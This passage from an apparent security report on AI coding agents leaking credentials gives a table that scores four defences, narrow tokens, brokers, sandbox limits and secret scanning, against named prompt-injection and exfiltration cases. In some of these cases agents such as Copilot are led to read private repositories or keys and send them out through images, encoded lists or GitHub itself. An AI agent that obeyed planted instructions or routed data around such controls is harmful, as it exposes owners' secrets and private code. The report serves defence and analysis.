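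Many owners still do not act. The median credential in Truffle Security's study had been public for 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. Replacing a secret takes work because the owner has to find and update every program that uses it, and any program they miss will stop working. GitHub took nine months to clear more than 20,000 alerts across 15,000 of its own repositories.

Revoking exposed tokens quickly would have helped most where thieves used a token long after it was exposed, as with Cline's npm token and some of the tokens in Gheist. It helps less against a fast automated attack.

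### The controls against the cases

The ratings in the table assume that each control worked as intended and that everything else happened as it did. An attacker who knew about the control might have found another way to get the data out. "Limited" means that the control would have reduced the damage or stopped only part of the leak. A narrow token covers one project and expires soon after the task.

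| Case | Narrow token | Broker | Sandbox and outbound limits | Secret scanning and push protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamoLeak | Stopped, if the chat could open only the repository on screen | Unaffected: Copilot found the keys in stored code | Unaffected: the images came through GitHub's own domain | Limited: could have kept recognisable keys out of the code, but not the private issue |
| RoguePilot | Limited: the token already covered one repository, which an attacker could still take over | Stopped: the Codespace would have held no token | Stopped, if the limits also covered the editor's schema downloads | Unaffected: the token left in a web address |
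| Codex branch name | Limited: one repository exposed instead of all | Stopped, if the broker also handled the code download | Stopped, if the limits applied during setup | Unaffected: the token was never in a commit |
| Khan's edited issue | Unaffected: the stored build secrets would still have been valid | Unaffected: a separate job received the secrets | Unaffected: that job ran outside the agent's firewall | Unaffected: the workflow file contained no secrets |
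| Comment and Control | Limited: other keys in the job were also exposed | Stopped: the agent's environment would have held no keys | Unaffected: the keys left through GitHub | Limited: could catch a key in plain text, but Copilot encoded its list |
| GitHub MCP server leak and GitLost | Stopped: the private repositories would have been out of reach | Unaffected: the agents requested private files without seeing a token | Unaffected: the text left through GitHub | Unaffected: the text contained no keys |
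| Adversa's test of Copilot CLI | Unaffected: the secrets were in a file on the developer's disk | Limited: protects only secrets moved out of that file | Stopped: the server was not an approved address | Unaffected: the file went straight to the server |
| Nx malware | Limited: stolen tokens would have opened less, for less time | Limited: the malware could still read other secrets on the disk | Unaffected: the malware ran outside the assistant's sandbox | Unaffected: more than 1,000 uploaded GitHub tokens still worked |
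| Cline release | Limited: a token for one release could not be reused, but a hijacked release job could use it | Limited: an attacker could not copy the token, but might still ask to publish | Limited: a release job has to be able to reach npm | Unaffected: the release contained no secret to find |
| Gheist | Limited: older tokens would have expired, and each would have opened one repository | Unaffected: GitHub passed the secrets to build jobs | Unaffected: the data left through GitHub | Unaffected: the workflow encoded the secrets |
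| Claude Code's settings file | Limited: leaked tokens would have expired, but database passwords would not | Stopped, if the broker also handled database logins | Unaffected: the file reached GitHub in an ordinary upload | Limited: two scanners both missed 215 of 1,122 files |
| PixelLeak | Stopped: the agents could not have created new repositories | Unaffected: an agent could ask the broker to create one | Unaffected: the images went to GitHub | Unaffected: the scanners read text, not images |
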